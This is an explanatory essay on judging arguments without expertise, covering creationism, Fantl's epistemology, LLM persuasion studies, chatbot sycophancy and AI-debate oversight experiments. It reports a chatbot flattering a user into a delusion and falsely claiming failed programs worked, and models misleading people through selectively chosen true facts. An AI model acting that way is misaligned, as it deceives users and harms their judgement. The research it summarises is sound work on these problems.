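The TalkOrigins Archive, a website run by defenders of evolution, has an *Index to Creationist Claims* with several hundred objections and a reply to each. Creationists have their own collections, such as *The Creation Answers Book*, and contributors to CreationWiki, a creationist encyclopedia, have written replies to the TalkOrigins index. If someone thinks of an objection to either side, that side has probably already answered it.

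For example, a creationist may object that evolution breaks the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder tends to increase. TalkOrigins replies that the law allows order to increase in one place if disorder increases more elsewhere, and that the Earth constantly receives energy from the sun. Critics ask young-earth creationists, who believe the universe is about 6,000 years old, how we can see galaxies millions of light years away. Creationists have answered that God created the light already on its way, that light used to travel much faster, or that clocks in distant space ran faster than clocks on Earth.

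Counting each answered objection as a little more evidence is a mistake, mainly because the answers aren't independent. People with the skill and motivation to answer 50 objections will probably answer the next one too, whether or not they are right. Suppose defenders of a true theory can always answer an objection, and defenders of a false one can answer it 98% of the time. If the answers were independent, a list of 300 would be more than 400 times as probable for a true theory as for a false one. But creationists could claim the same ratio for their list, and the two theories contradict each other.

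A layperson also can't tell a crank theory from a correct one by whether its supporters admit mistakes. The creationist organisation Answers in Genesis has published a list of arguments that it says creationists should stop using.

A better test is whether people have used a theory to find something they wouldn't otherwise have expected. Palaeontologists knew of fish in older rocks and four-legged animals in younger ones, so Neil Shubin and his colleagues searched rocks of an age in between, about 375 million years, in the Canadian Arctic. In 2004 they found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with a neck and the beginnings of a wrist. Creationists have since offered explanations of the fossil, but their theory gave nobody a reason to look for it in those rocks.

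Laypeople can check a theory's predictions without knowing much about fossils, as long as they count the failures too. Velikovsky correctly predicted that Venus would be hot, but he also predicted that its clouds would contain hydrocarbons, and they turned out to be mostly sulphuric acid. His supporters mention the correct prediction more often.

Checking whether the answers fit together also helps. The reply about thermodynamics relies on the same physics that engineers use to design refrigerators. The three replies about starlight are rival explanations, each of which creationists proposed to solve that one problem. A reader who takes the objections one at a time may never notice this.

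### When the same persuader argues both sides

Alexander's premise was that false arguments convince him as easily as true ones, but he was comparing different authors, and Velikovsky may have been a better writer than the archaeologists. Experiments can avoid differences between authors by having the same person or AI system argue for both true and false claims.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten questions with two options each, and paid them for correct answers. Some people worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person paid for persuading them or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, much as in the consultancy condition of AI debate experiments.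 A second study used another model, DeepSeek v3, and a partly different set of questions.

| Persuader | Correct when alone | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | Share of changed answers that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70% | 78% | 62% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 82% | 55% | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75% | 84% | 58% | 68% |

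The last column rests on the assumption that persuaders never drove anyone away from the answer they argued for. On that assumption, people who let Claude change their answer were slightly more likely to end up wrong than right.

The arguments did contain some information. Claude won over about 41% of the people who would have been wrong and misled about 22% of those who would have been right, so it was about 1.9 times as likely to change someone's mind when it argued for the correct answer. But people's own answers were right 70% of the time, so the opposite answer started with only a 30% chance of being correct. A ratio of 1.9 raises that to 45%, which means that even people who were convinced would have been right more often if they had kept their first answer.

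People learned to be more careful with the AI systems. Their agreement with Claude's false arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their agreement with its true ones fell by too little to distinguish from chance. They followed Claude 60% of the time after a question on which it had argued for the wrong answer and they had stayed at least 80% confident of the right one, compared with 73% otherwise. They could learn this because they knew some of the answers, whereas a reader of *Ages in Chaos* who knows no ancient history has no way to tell when the book is wrong.

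Conspiracy theories are closer to Velikovsky's case. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months. Because the AI argued only against the theories, the result doesn't show that good evidence persuades people better than bad evidence.

In a follow-up by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing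 for it raised belief by 13.6.

People also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as slightly stronger than those against it, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8. This may not hold for other models, because when the researchers pooled broader ratings from all four experiments, the AI that argued against the theories did better.

One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the AI argued for this, they were 99% confident. Another AI then corrected the false claims, and their confidence fell to 10%. Velikovsky, and then his critics, had similarly persuaded Alexander.

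On average, then, falsehood was about as persuasive as truth. But very large shifts in belief were about 2.3 times as likely when the AI argued against the theory, which usually put it on the side of the truth. Belief moved at least 40 points in the AI's direction for 16% of people when the AI argued against the theory and 7% when it argued for it.

In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief in a theory by 11.0 points when it argued against it, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued in favor. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, it didn't really do so. When it did, it kept about two thirds of its usual effect by choosing true facts that gave a false impression. A listener could have checked each fact and found nothing wrong, because the AI misled by leaving things out.

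Newer models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 23.2 points when the researchers told it to argue for them and lowered belief by 17.1 points when told to argue against them. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for them and lowered belief by 14.0 points even when told to raise it. Being convinced by GPT-5.2 was therefore better evidence than being convinced by Claude, but listeners would have had to know how each model behaved when told to mislead, which they couldn't have learned from the arguments.

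Some people seem reluctant to endorse a theory publicly even when they are convinced of it. Participants in the last experiment wrote mock social media posts before and after their conversation. Arguments against the theory cut the share willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points, but arguments for it raised that share by at most about 9 points, even with models that changed beliefs equally in both directions.

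### A critic who always agrees

Laypeople who don't trust their own judgement can ask someone else to look for holes, and many now ask a chatbot. Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, did this repeatedly in May 2025. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* describes how a question about pi led to 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT over three weeks. Brooks had no history of mental illness and hadn't finished high school. He came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics in which numbers change over time, and that it could break the encryption that protects the world's payments.

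He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. When he mentioned his lack of education, it listed people without degrees who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci. When all but one of the security experts he contacted ignored his warnings, it told him they were silent because his findings were so serious. This was an immunizing strategy because it treated the experts' silence as support for his theory, although they would also have ignored a worthless one.

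The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the work for the newspaper and was not persuaded. He noticed that it mixed technical terms with looser meanings of the same words. ChatGPT had at first written real programs to test the theory, but when they made little progress it falsely reported that they had worked, and Brooks couldn't tell the difference.

The reassurances were worthless as evidence because a critic who approves of everything is equally likely to pass a sound theory and a flawed one, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. Asking the same critic again doesn't help. If 50 independent critics had each had just a 10% chance of finding a hole in a flawed theory, and never raised false alarms, their approval would have favoured the theory by a factor of nearly 200. Brooks had 50 answers from one critic, and all its earlier praise was still in the conversation.

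Chatbots tend to agree with their users partly because companies train them on people's ratings, and people like agreement. This tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, makes the detection rate depend on how someone asks. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), Brooks also took his theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini. At first he asked leading questions, and Gemini answered that if the theory worked he would be a modern Einstein. A week later he described the theory more neutrally, as a hypothetical case, and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that he had made such a discovery at close to zero.

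A different chatbot would not have been enough. When journalists gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the ChatGPT conversation and asked them to continue it, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full transcript. He says in Nolan (2025), *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI already had software that could detect the excessive praise but hadn't connected it to its other safety measures. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Brooks is suing OpenAI.

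Other people have had similar experiences. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Nine had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to users or their ideas. Because the study selected people who reported harm, these figures don't show how chatbots usually behave. It also counted summaries of what the user had said as sycophancy, though a summary needn't express agreement.

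Outside such conversations, chatbots can be much better critics. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 504 competition problems so that each asked for a proof of something false. GPT-5, the best model at the time, went along with the false claim in 29% of cases. On the problems that called for a full proof, it went along with 22% of the false claims when it could solve the original problem and 48% when it couldn't. Some of these failures may therefore reflect a lack of ability rather than a tendency to agree with the user. Newer models are much better at mathematics, but they may still be least reliable on the questions they find hardest.

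Knowing that a critic is sycophantic helps only partly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user discussing a claim with a chatbot. In each round, the user gives an opinion and the chatbot replies with evidence. An impartial chatbot picks a true piece of evidence at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the user's opinion.

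When a chatbot was always sycophantic and the simulated users didn't know it, half of them became at least 99% confident of something false. Limiting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention.

Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic did much better. They were misled most by chatbots that invented evidence in only some rounds and were honest in the others. Users soon learned to ignore a chatbot that nearly always agreed, but they had reason to keep listening to one that was sometimes informative. Even so, perfectly rational users who know how the chatbot works will become 99% confident of something false in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. This limit doesn't apply to real people, who reason less well and often don't suspect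 the chatbot.

Brooks could also have tested his claim about encryption without a critic. Anyone who can break a code can read a message written in it without the key. The only expert who answered his warnings sent him puzzles that tested this ability, and if he had tried to solve them without relying on ChatGPT to report the results, he would have found that his method didn't work.

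## Is it reasonable to reject an argument you cannot fault?

Scott Alexander won't change his mind about the early Bronze Age, even when someone gives him an argument he can't fault. Many people would call this closed-minded, and it would fit the definition that the philosopher Jeremy Fantl gives in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). But Fantl argues that people should sometimes be closed-minded.

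### Following the argument

Fantl thinks someone breaks a promise to hear you out with an open mind by adding that you won't persuade them in the slightest, even if they find every step convincing and can't see anything wrong. On the account he defends, which he calls the Platonic conception, an open-minded reader is willing to become less sure that an argument's conclusion is false if they have spent significant time on it, find each step compelling and can't locate a flaw. They must also set aside prejudice and self-interest, and follow ordinary standards of inquiry, such as listening to more than one side.

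The name comes from Plato's dialogues, whose speakers often agree that they must either refute a claim or accept it. The Platonic conception is less demanding than that rule, because a reader can become less sure of a belief and still hold it. It is only a definition, so it doesn't settle whether people should always be open-minded. John Stuart Mill came close to saying they should. He wrote in 1859 that someone who can't refute the reasons on the other side has no ground for preferring either opinion. Fantl thinks Mill was wrong about many cases.

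### How knowledge could survive

Fantl starts from the claim that people know some controversial things, such as that vaccines don't cause autism. He calls an argument misleading when its conclusion is false, so anyone who knows that a conclusion is false can work out that every argument for it is misleading, even without knowing what is wrong with the argument. In his example, a murderer learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The murderer has no idea how they got there, but still knows who committed the murder.

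The next premise is that people can easily miss a flaw. Controversial questions attract clever people who want to build convincing arguments, often with methods that a layperson can't check. So for almost anything controversial that a layperson knows, there could easily be an argument against it that they couldn't fault. Fantl quotes Thomas Kelly's observation that someone who dismisses such an argument is being modest about their own ability to find flaws, although the dismissal may seem arrogant.

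Finally, people who already knew that there could easily be an argument they could not fault learn little when they meet one. Fantl compares them to Sam Gamgee in *The Lord of the Rings*, who looks into a magic mirror, sees his home being destroyed and wants to turn back. Galadriel reminds him that he decided to go on knowing that evil things might well be happening there. If people had strong enough support for a belief while expecting clever arguments against it, they will often still have enough to know that they are right after finding one.

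Philosophers who accept all this reasoning may still deny that people know controversial things, because equally sensible people disagree about them. Fantl answers that even philosophers who think disagreement should lower our confidence look for ways to keep some controversial beliefs. This shows how much they want to avoid general doubt, but they may not be able to. His examples are more persuasive, since few people would say, for instance, that historians stop knowing the Holocaust happened because some people deny it.

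### Moore's pencil

In the twentieth century G. E. Moore used a similar move against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that nobody knows for certain that ordinary objects exist. Moore picked out four assumptions in the argument. One was that nobody can have certain knowledge of something they infer by analogy or from past experience. Moore was inclined to reject this assumption, but his reply didn't depend on being right about which one was false. He was more certain that he was holding a pencil than that any one of the four was true.

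Russell reasoned from the assumptions to the conclusion. Moore reversed the argument, reasoning that because the conclusion was false, at least one assumption must be false. If either argument is valid, both are, so logic alone can't decide between them.

Probability limits what someone can consistently believe about such an argument. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that the conclusion of a valid argument with four premises is false. The premises then have at most a 1% chance of all being true, so at least one must have about a 25% or greater chance of being false. A reader who is also 90% sure of each premise is inconsistent and has to give something up. Moore advises giving up whatever they are least sure of.

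This is good advice about pencils, but anyone who is sure enough of a belief can use it to reject any argument against that belief. Hume could have used it to reject the geometers' proof that lines are infinitely divisible.

### Why amateurs might do better than experts

Fantl argues that amateurs can often dismiss an argument more safely than experts can. An amateur who finds no flaw in a statistical argument has learned little about whether it is sound, because they would probably have found none even if it were misleading. An expert who finds no flaw has more reason to think the argument may be sound.

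His reasoning uses Bayes' theorem. Suppose an amateur and an expert are both 99% sure that an argument is misleading. Each would find no flaw in 90% of arguments that aren't misleading. The amateur would also fail to find a flaw in 70% of misleading arguments, but the expert would fail in only 5%. After finding no flaw in this argument, the amateur should still be 98.7% sure that it is misleading, but the expert should be only 85% sure.

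Fantl's boldest claim is that people often shouldn't lower their confidence at all. This is too strong for an amateur who is even slightly better than chance at finding flaws, because their failure to find one must count a little in the argument's favour. The amateur in this example should lose only 0.3 percentage points of confidence, but after ten unrelated arguments of the same quality, their confidence should have fallen from 99% to 89%. Someone who dismisses each argument separately, without lowering their confidence, will miss this larger drop.

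Amateurs also need some reason to believe they are competent to judge. Otherwise they would have to distrust their own side's case as much as the other side's. Fantl gives the example of someone who accepts that people are warming the planet because climate scientists agree that they are. This person may be unable to judge climate data, but they have relied on other people's word all their life. If a dissenting scientist shows them a technical argument, they can distrust their reaction to it and keep trusting the consensus.

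Fantl limits the claim with another example. A surgeon tells you that you have broken a bone in your wrist. At a second doctor's office you see your X-ray, with the bone circled and a note saying that no fracture is visible, and you can't see one either. Even though you are an amateur at reading X-rays, you should become less sure that the bone is broken, because if it were, you wouldn't expect to find an X-ray that would convince many people it wasn't. On a controversial question, however, you should expect convincing arguments on both sides.

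The theory also gives authors a reason to present the other side's case well. Fantl thinks good objections teach readers what can go wrong with an argument of that kind, so if they still find no flaw, they have better evidence that there isn't one. This should work when an author includes the most damaging objections. The seller of magnetic bracelets answered only the placebo objection, which taught readers to check for that flaw but made them no better at finding others.

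### The dogmatism paradox

If people can dismiss any argument against what they know, it may seem that they never need to consider new evidence. Saul Kripke raised this problem in a 1972 lecture at Cambridge. According to the philosopher Rodrigo Borges, Gilbert Harman discussed a version of it in print long before Kripke published his own. *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone* (Simpson, 2024) quotes Harman's version: If I know that something is true, I know that any evidence against it is misleading. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. So once I know something, I can disregard all future evidence against it.

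Suppose a librarian sees Tom steal a book, and so knows that he did it. Several reliable people then say that Tom was abroad that day. By Kripke's reasoning, the librarian could ignore them. Harman's answer, which became the standard one, is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. After hearing these people, the librarian may no longer know that Tom stole the book, and so may no longer know that they are wrong.

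Maria Lasonen-Aarnio objects that the standard answer doesn't deal with weak evidence. If a single unreliable witness speaks up for Tom, the librarian still knows he is guilty. It seems reasonable for the librarian to become slightly less sure, but odd to do so because of evidence the librarian knows is misleading. Sharon and Spectre, in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, also think the standard answer solves only a limited part of the puzzle. They suggest that the puzzle threatens a principle called closure, roughly that people can know whatever they correctly deduce from what they know.

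Simpson rejects the first step of Kripke's reasoning. Suppose Elena knows that she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. But she realises that if a trustworthy friend told her the exam was off, she would have no good reason to think the friend was wrong. So she knows about the exam without knowing that all evidence against it would be misleading. If this is right, it also undermines Fantl's argument, which relies on the same step.

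Fantl accepts Kripke's conclusion that people may disregard arguments against what they know, as long as they still know it. If many respected historians announced that George Washington was not the first American president and that earlier accounts were a hoax, we would no longer know that he was, and should become less sure. But Fantl thinks that before they speak, we should be unwilling to change our minds. One reviewer of his book concluded that on this view, anyone who hears that the historians are about to appear on television should change the channel.

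Another solution is to treat knowledge as very high confidence short of certainty. The librarian can then be 99% sure that any evidence in Tom's favour will be misleading, and still let strong evidence overturn that judgement. Fantl rejects this because he thinks it is absurd for a shipowner to say that the ship is seaworthy and that they had better check whether it is. But the remark sounds absurd mainly because it says without qualification that the ship is seaworthy. The shipowner could sensibly say that the ship is almost certainly seaworthy and that an inspection is cheap.

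### The same rule, right and wrong

Under Fantl's rule, people should dismiss arguments against their view when they know that they are right. A person who denies global warming could use this rule to ignore climate scientists. Fantl replies that people can misapply any rule if they are wrong about when it applies. The denier doesn't know that global warming is false, so the rule doesn't apply.

It is right to dismiss some arguments even if you cannot fault them, such as this proof that 1 = 0. Let a and b both equal 1, so that a² = ab. Subtract b² from both sides to get a² − b² = ab − b², or (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Divide both sides by (a − b) to get a + b = b. So 2 = 1, and subtracting 1 from both sides gives 1 = 0. Many people who remember some school algebra can follow every line without seeing the hole, but they should still be certain that there is one. The error is dividing by (a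 − b), which is zero, because division by zero is undefined.

Fantl's book also includes a case where the same rule lets people hold on to an error. Some people argue that Lee Harvey Oswald could not have shot President Kennedy as the official account describes. They say his rifle needed 2.3 seconds per shot, so three shots would have taken 6.9 seconds, but the official account allows only 5.6. The reply is that the timing starts with the first shot, so Oswald had to reload only twice, which takes 4.6 seconds.

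Suppose a believer in the first argument finds every step of this reply convincing and has no answer to it, but still insists that something must be wrong with it because nobody can fire three shots in 5.6 seconds with a rifle that needs 2.3 seconds for each. The algebra reader reasoned the same way. Fantl could correctly say that the rule never applied, because the believer never knew that Oswald lacked the time. But the believer feels as sure as the algebra reader does and can't use this answer to discover the mistake.

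They could find out by asking what their confidence depends on. The algebra reader knows from counting that 1 is not 0, and that knowledge doesn't depend on the algebra. The Oswald believer's only reason was the multiplication, and the reply shows what is wrong with it. In Drescher's terms, the algebra counters the reader's belief, while the reply about the rifle invalidates the believer's only reason. A reader can therefore set aside every reason the new argument attacks and see how sure they would be from the remaining reasons alone. This is harder when a belief has built up over years and the reader no longer remembers where it came from.

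### Ballantyne and McCormick reply

In a symposium on the book, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne suggested instead that open-minded people are willing to keep thinking about an argument, and needn't decide in advance whether they would let it persuade them. Fantl answered that someone who might rob a bank, depending on how many customers were inside, is already willing to rob it. He added that a scholar could spend a lifetime thinking about Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves without ever suspecting that Zeno was right. That scholar keeps thinking about the arguments but isn't open-minded about them.

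Ballantyne accepts that readers can dismiss an article in which scientists paid by the tobacco industry deny that smoking causes cancer, even if they can't find the mistake. But he thinks this is because they know what independent researchers have concluded and who paid for the article. Fantl thinks readers can sometimes dismiss an argument just because its conclusion feels obviously false. Ballantyne objects that amateurs' sense of what is obvious in a specialised subject hasn't developed through contact with the evidence, so if they are right, it is by luck.

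Ballantyne also imagines an amateur who realises that an expert who found no flaw would have to change their mind, and asks why the amateur should be allowed to stay confident just because they never did the work. Fantl replied that the amateur can equally assume that an expert would find the flaw. With the earlier numbers, he is right. After their own failed search, an amateur who started out 99% sure should think there is about a 94% chance that the expert would report a flaw. An amateur who started out 60% sure should put the chance at only about 56%. So Fantl's reply works only for amateurs who had good reasons to be so sure, and Ballantyne's point about obviousness gives many amateurs cause to doubt that they had such reasons. Fantl agrees that amateurs may lose their knowledge if they learn that an expert has looked and found nothing.

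In *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, McCormick (2024) accepts that people rarely have to be open-minded about claims they know are false. But she thinks they should discuss such claims more often than Fantl recommends. Her example is a friend who loses their job, spends months at home on social media and starts to believe parts of the QAnon conspiracy theory. You can ask how they came to believe it and listen with sympathy, without being willing to believe it yourself.

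Fantl worries that such conversations work only if the friend wrongly thinks you are open to persuasion. McCormick answers that people can keep some thoughts to themselves without deceiving anyone. Fantl agrees that honest persuasion is possible but thinks few people can manage it, because the friend wants a point-by-point answer and may refuse to talk to you if you have no interest in learning from them. There is also a risk that, when you can't answer one of the friend's points, you will treat this as a problem of tactics and never ask whether the friend could be right.

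### Objections that nobody made

Ballantyne has also written about evidence that people know they haven't seen. In an example that Fantl discusses, you studied a question in economics fifteen years ago and reached a careful opinion. A quick search now turns up hundreds of articles and books on it that you haven't read. Your old reasons still seem right to you, but some of the new work evidently challenges them. Ballantyne thinks that in many such cases holding the old opinion is no longer rational.

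He makes a similar point about objections that nobody has raised. Many people who could have become philosophers never did, for example because they died young or had no chance to study. If they had joined the debate, some would probably have thought of objections that everyone else missed. So someone who has answered every published objection to a philosophical argument should still expect that there are good objections they haven't had to answer.

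An absent philosopher might have found a hole in an argument that nobody has faulted, which is a reason to be less impressed by it. It is also a reason to be less sure of one's own grounds for rejecting the conclusion, since those might have holes that absent philosophers would have found. If only a few people have studied the question, both effects could be large, and most people should end up closer to undecided. The effects should be much smaller for a belief such as that 1 is not 0, which people have had every opportunity to refute. Fantl is more optimistic than Ballantyne about controversial beliefs. He thinks people can still know that the Holocaust happened when they are aware of many books denying it that they have never read.

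### Choosing between rival experts

Laypeople who don't trust their own reaction to an argument can rely on experts, but experts disagree too. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) asks how a novice should decide which of two rival experts to believe. Suppose two surgeons disagree about whether a patient needs an operation. The patient can't interpret the scans, but can see that one surgeon answers every objection while the other keeps repeating the same claim. Goldman thinks the patient can treat this as a sign that the first surgeon knows more, even without understanding why the answers are good. He calls this indirect argumentative justification.

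The novice can also find out how many other experts agree with each side, what qualifications the two rivals have, whether either has something to gain, and how often each has been right before.

Performance in a dispute is a weak sign of expertise. Goldman himself warns that skilled debaters and well-coached speakers can seem better informed than they are. A novice can tell that an expert has replied, but often can't tell whether the reply is any good, and both sides may have many replies, as creationists and biologists do.

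Suppose the expert who is right looks better in 60% of disputes. A novice who starts with no idea which of two experts is right should then be 60% confident in the one who looks better. If that expert is a lone dissenter whom the novice initially gave only a 10% chance of being right, the novice should raise that chance to 14%.

Counting experts is more informative if they reached their opinions separately. Goldman points out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's opinion if they believe whatever the guru says. The most useful evidence is often a record of past predictions. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculation of the date of an eclipse, but can go outside on that day and look. Philosophers and historians seldom make predictions that a novice could check.

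Some later critics think novices can't use any of these signs well enough, because judging them takes expertise. The patient may not know which qualifications matter for this operation, or whether a surgeon with a high success rate accepts only the easy cases.

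## Do people who judge AI debates pick the right side?

A patient who hears two surgeons disagree may learn of a flaw in one surgeon's case because the other points it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two systems argue for their answers, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system has a reason to find holes in the other's argument, because exposing one can win the debate, so the judge only has to recognise a hole once it has been pointed out.

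### From question to verdict

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali. A judge who stopped listening there would choose Alaska. But Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she gives up and Bob wins.

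The debaters never compare beaches or prices. Alice could have raised any objection to Bali, so if she is good at debating, the one she chose, about the passport, was probably her best. The judge can therefore use a short debate to learn something about a much longer argument that nobody has time to read.

Irving and colleagues show how this could work with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them all, but Alice also has to say how many are in each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong too. Bob picks a half where her figure is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge can check whether that number is prime. This works because Bob can count primes, so he always knows which half to pick.

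Most questions can't be divided so neatly. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues said experiments would have to test. One of their worries was that a judge who already believes a false statement may keep believing it no matter what the opposing debater says.

### Stories the judge has not read

The early experiments used people as debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. These arguments didn't help judges who had not read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without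 the arguments as with them.

Longer debates gave better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. They chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, judges did equally well in both formats. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used stronger setups in which language models debated questions about stories hidden from the judges, and reported that human judges were right 88% of the time.

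The hidden stories probably explain much of this success. Judges started out knowing nothing, and in 91% of the debates Michael and colleagues ran, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software highlighted to show the judge they were genuine. A debater who lied about the story risked having the opponent quote the line that proved it. Consultants could quote as much per round as two debaters combined, but a dishonest consultant could leave out the damaging line. About half of the judges' errors in consultancy happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

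So these experiments show that an opponent can reveal a fact the other side omits. They provide less evidence about whether an opponent can expose faulty reasoning, or about disputes in which the judge has no text to trust.

### Debates about supersonic aircraft and black holes

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did not use hidden texts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 human judgments on ten topics in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Each topic had ten questions, each with one true and one false answer.

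The researchers used people's existing beliefs rather than assigning them. Each participant chose which of two general statements was true, such as that humans have built aircraft that fly faster than sound or that they haven't. If many more people chose one statement than the other, the researchers randomly dropped some of the larger group so that about half of the judges began with the false belief. Participants then answered a specific question, said how confident they were, read a debate and answered again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

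One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true answer was that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The false answer was that the government paid for research and lost interest after deciding that the flights weren't viable. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The copy defending the true answer cited Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. The other insisted that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and that you can't ban something that doesn't exist. Judges who remembered Concorde could dismiss this, but the others had only the two copies' conflicting claims to go on.

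The false answer in this example is also partly true, because the American government did fund a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without having experts check them, so some judges who were counted as wrong may have been partly right.

In the main debate experiment, 38 of 92 judges (41.3%) were right before reading the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. Nineteen corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy. Of 80 judges, 41 were right before talking to the consultant and 39 afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate judges' average confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, although their accuracy improved more.

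A score of 57.6% is still poor. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9% of the time. The improvement also looks large partly because this group started low. Changing answers at random would have raised its score towards 50%, though it would be very unlikely to produce 19 corrections and only four new mistakes.

Judges who began with the true general belief went from 62% to 70% correct. Those who began with the false one improved more, from 20% to 44%, but were still wrong more often than right. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 58%, about the same as the main group, but this could have been due to chance.

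### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the truth of claims about COVID-19, a subject many people feel strongly about. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. The judges were 34 people who accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and judges could question them.

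Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points in both groups, from 64% to 71% among mainstream judges and from 62% to 69% among sceptics. The study's summary instead reports debate's lead over consultancy, which was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics, though the lead among sceptics could be due to chance. The leads differ mostly because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63% to 56% and raised sceptics' accuracy from 59% to 64%.

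The table compares the two studies. The last two columns, which we calculated from the published percentages, show how many of the judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it, and how many of those who started with a right answer gave it up.

| Questions and format | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology, consultancy | 51% | 49% | 41% | 44% |
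| Science and technology, debate | 41% | 58% | 35% | 11% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 61% | 60% | 46% | 31% |
| COVID-19, debate | 63% | 70% | 45% | 15% |

Debate did better than consultancy because far fewer people gave up a right answer. It did not correct more wrong answers. Consultants argued for the truth half the time and were persuasive when they did. Adding an opponent seems to have mattered mainly when the first speaker was arguing for something false.

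In both studies, judges whose first answer was wrong were about three times as likely to change it after a debate as judges whose first answer was right. So a change of mind after a debate is moderate evidence for the new answer. In the COVID-19 study, people who changed their answer ended up right 63% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% after a consultancy.

### Three judges instead of one

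Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges might make up for individual bias. Carro and colleagues tested this after their experiment by sorting judges who had read the same debate into groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of the 72 groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% was the best result of any human format in the study, with about one verdict in three still wrong.

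Simple arithmetic predicts roughly this result. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 65% of the time. It would take about 40 such judges to reach 90%.

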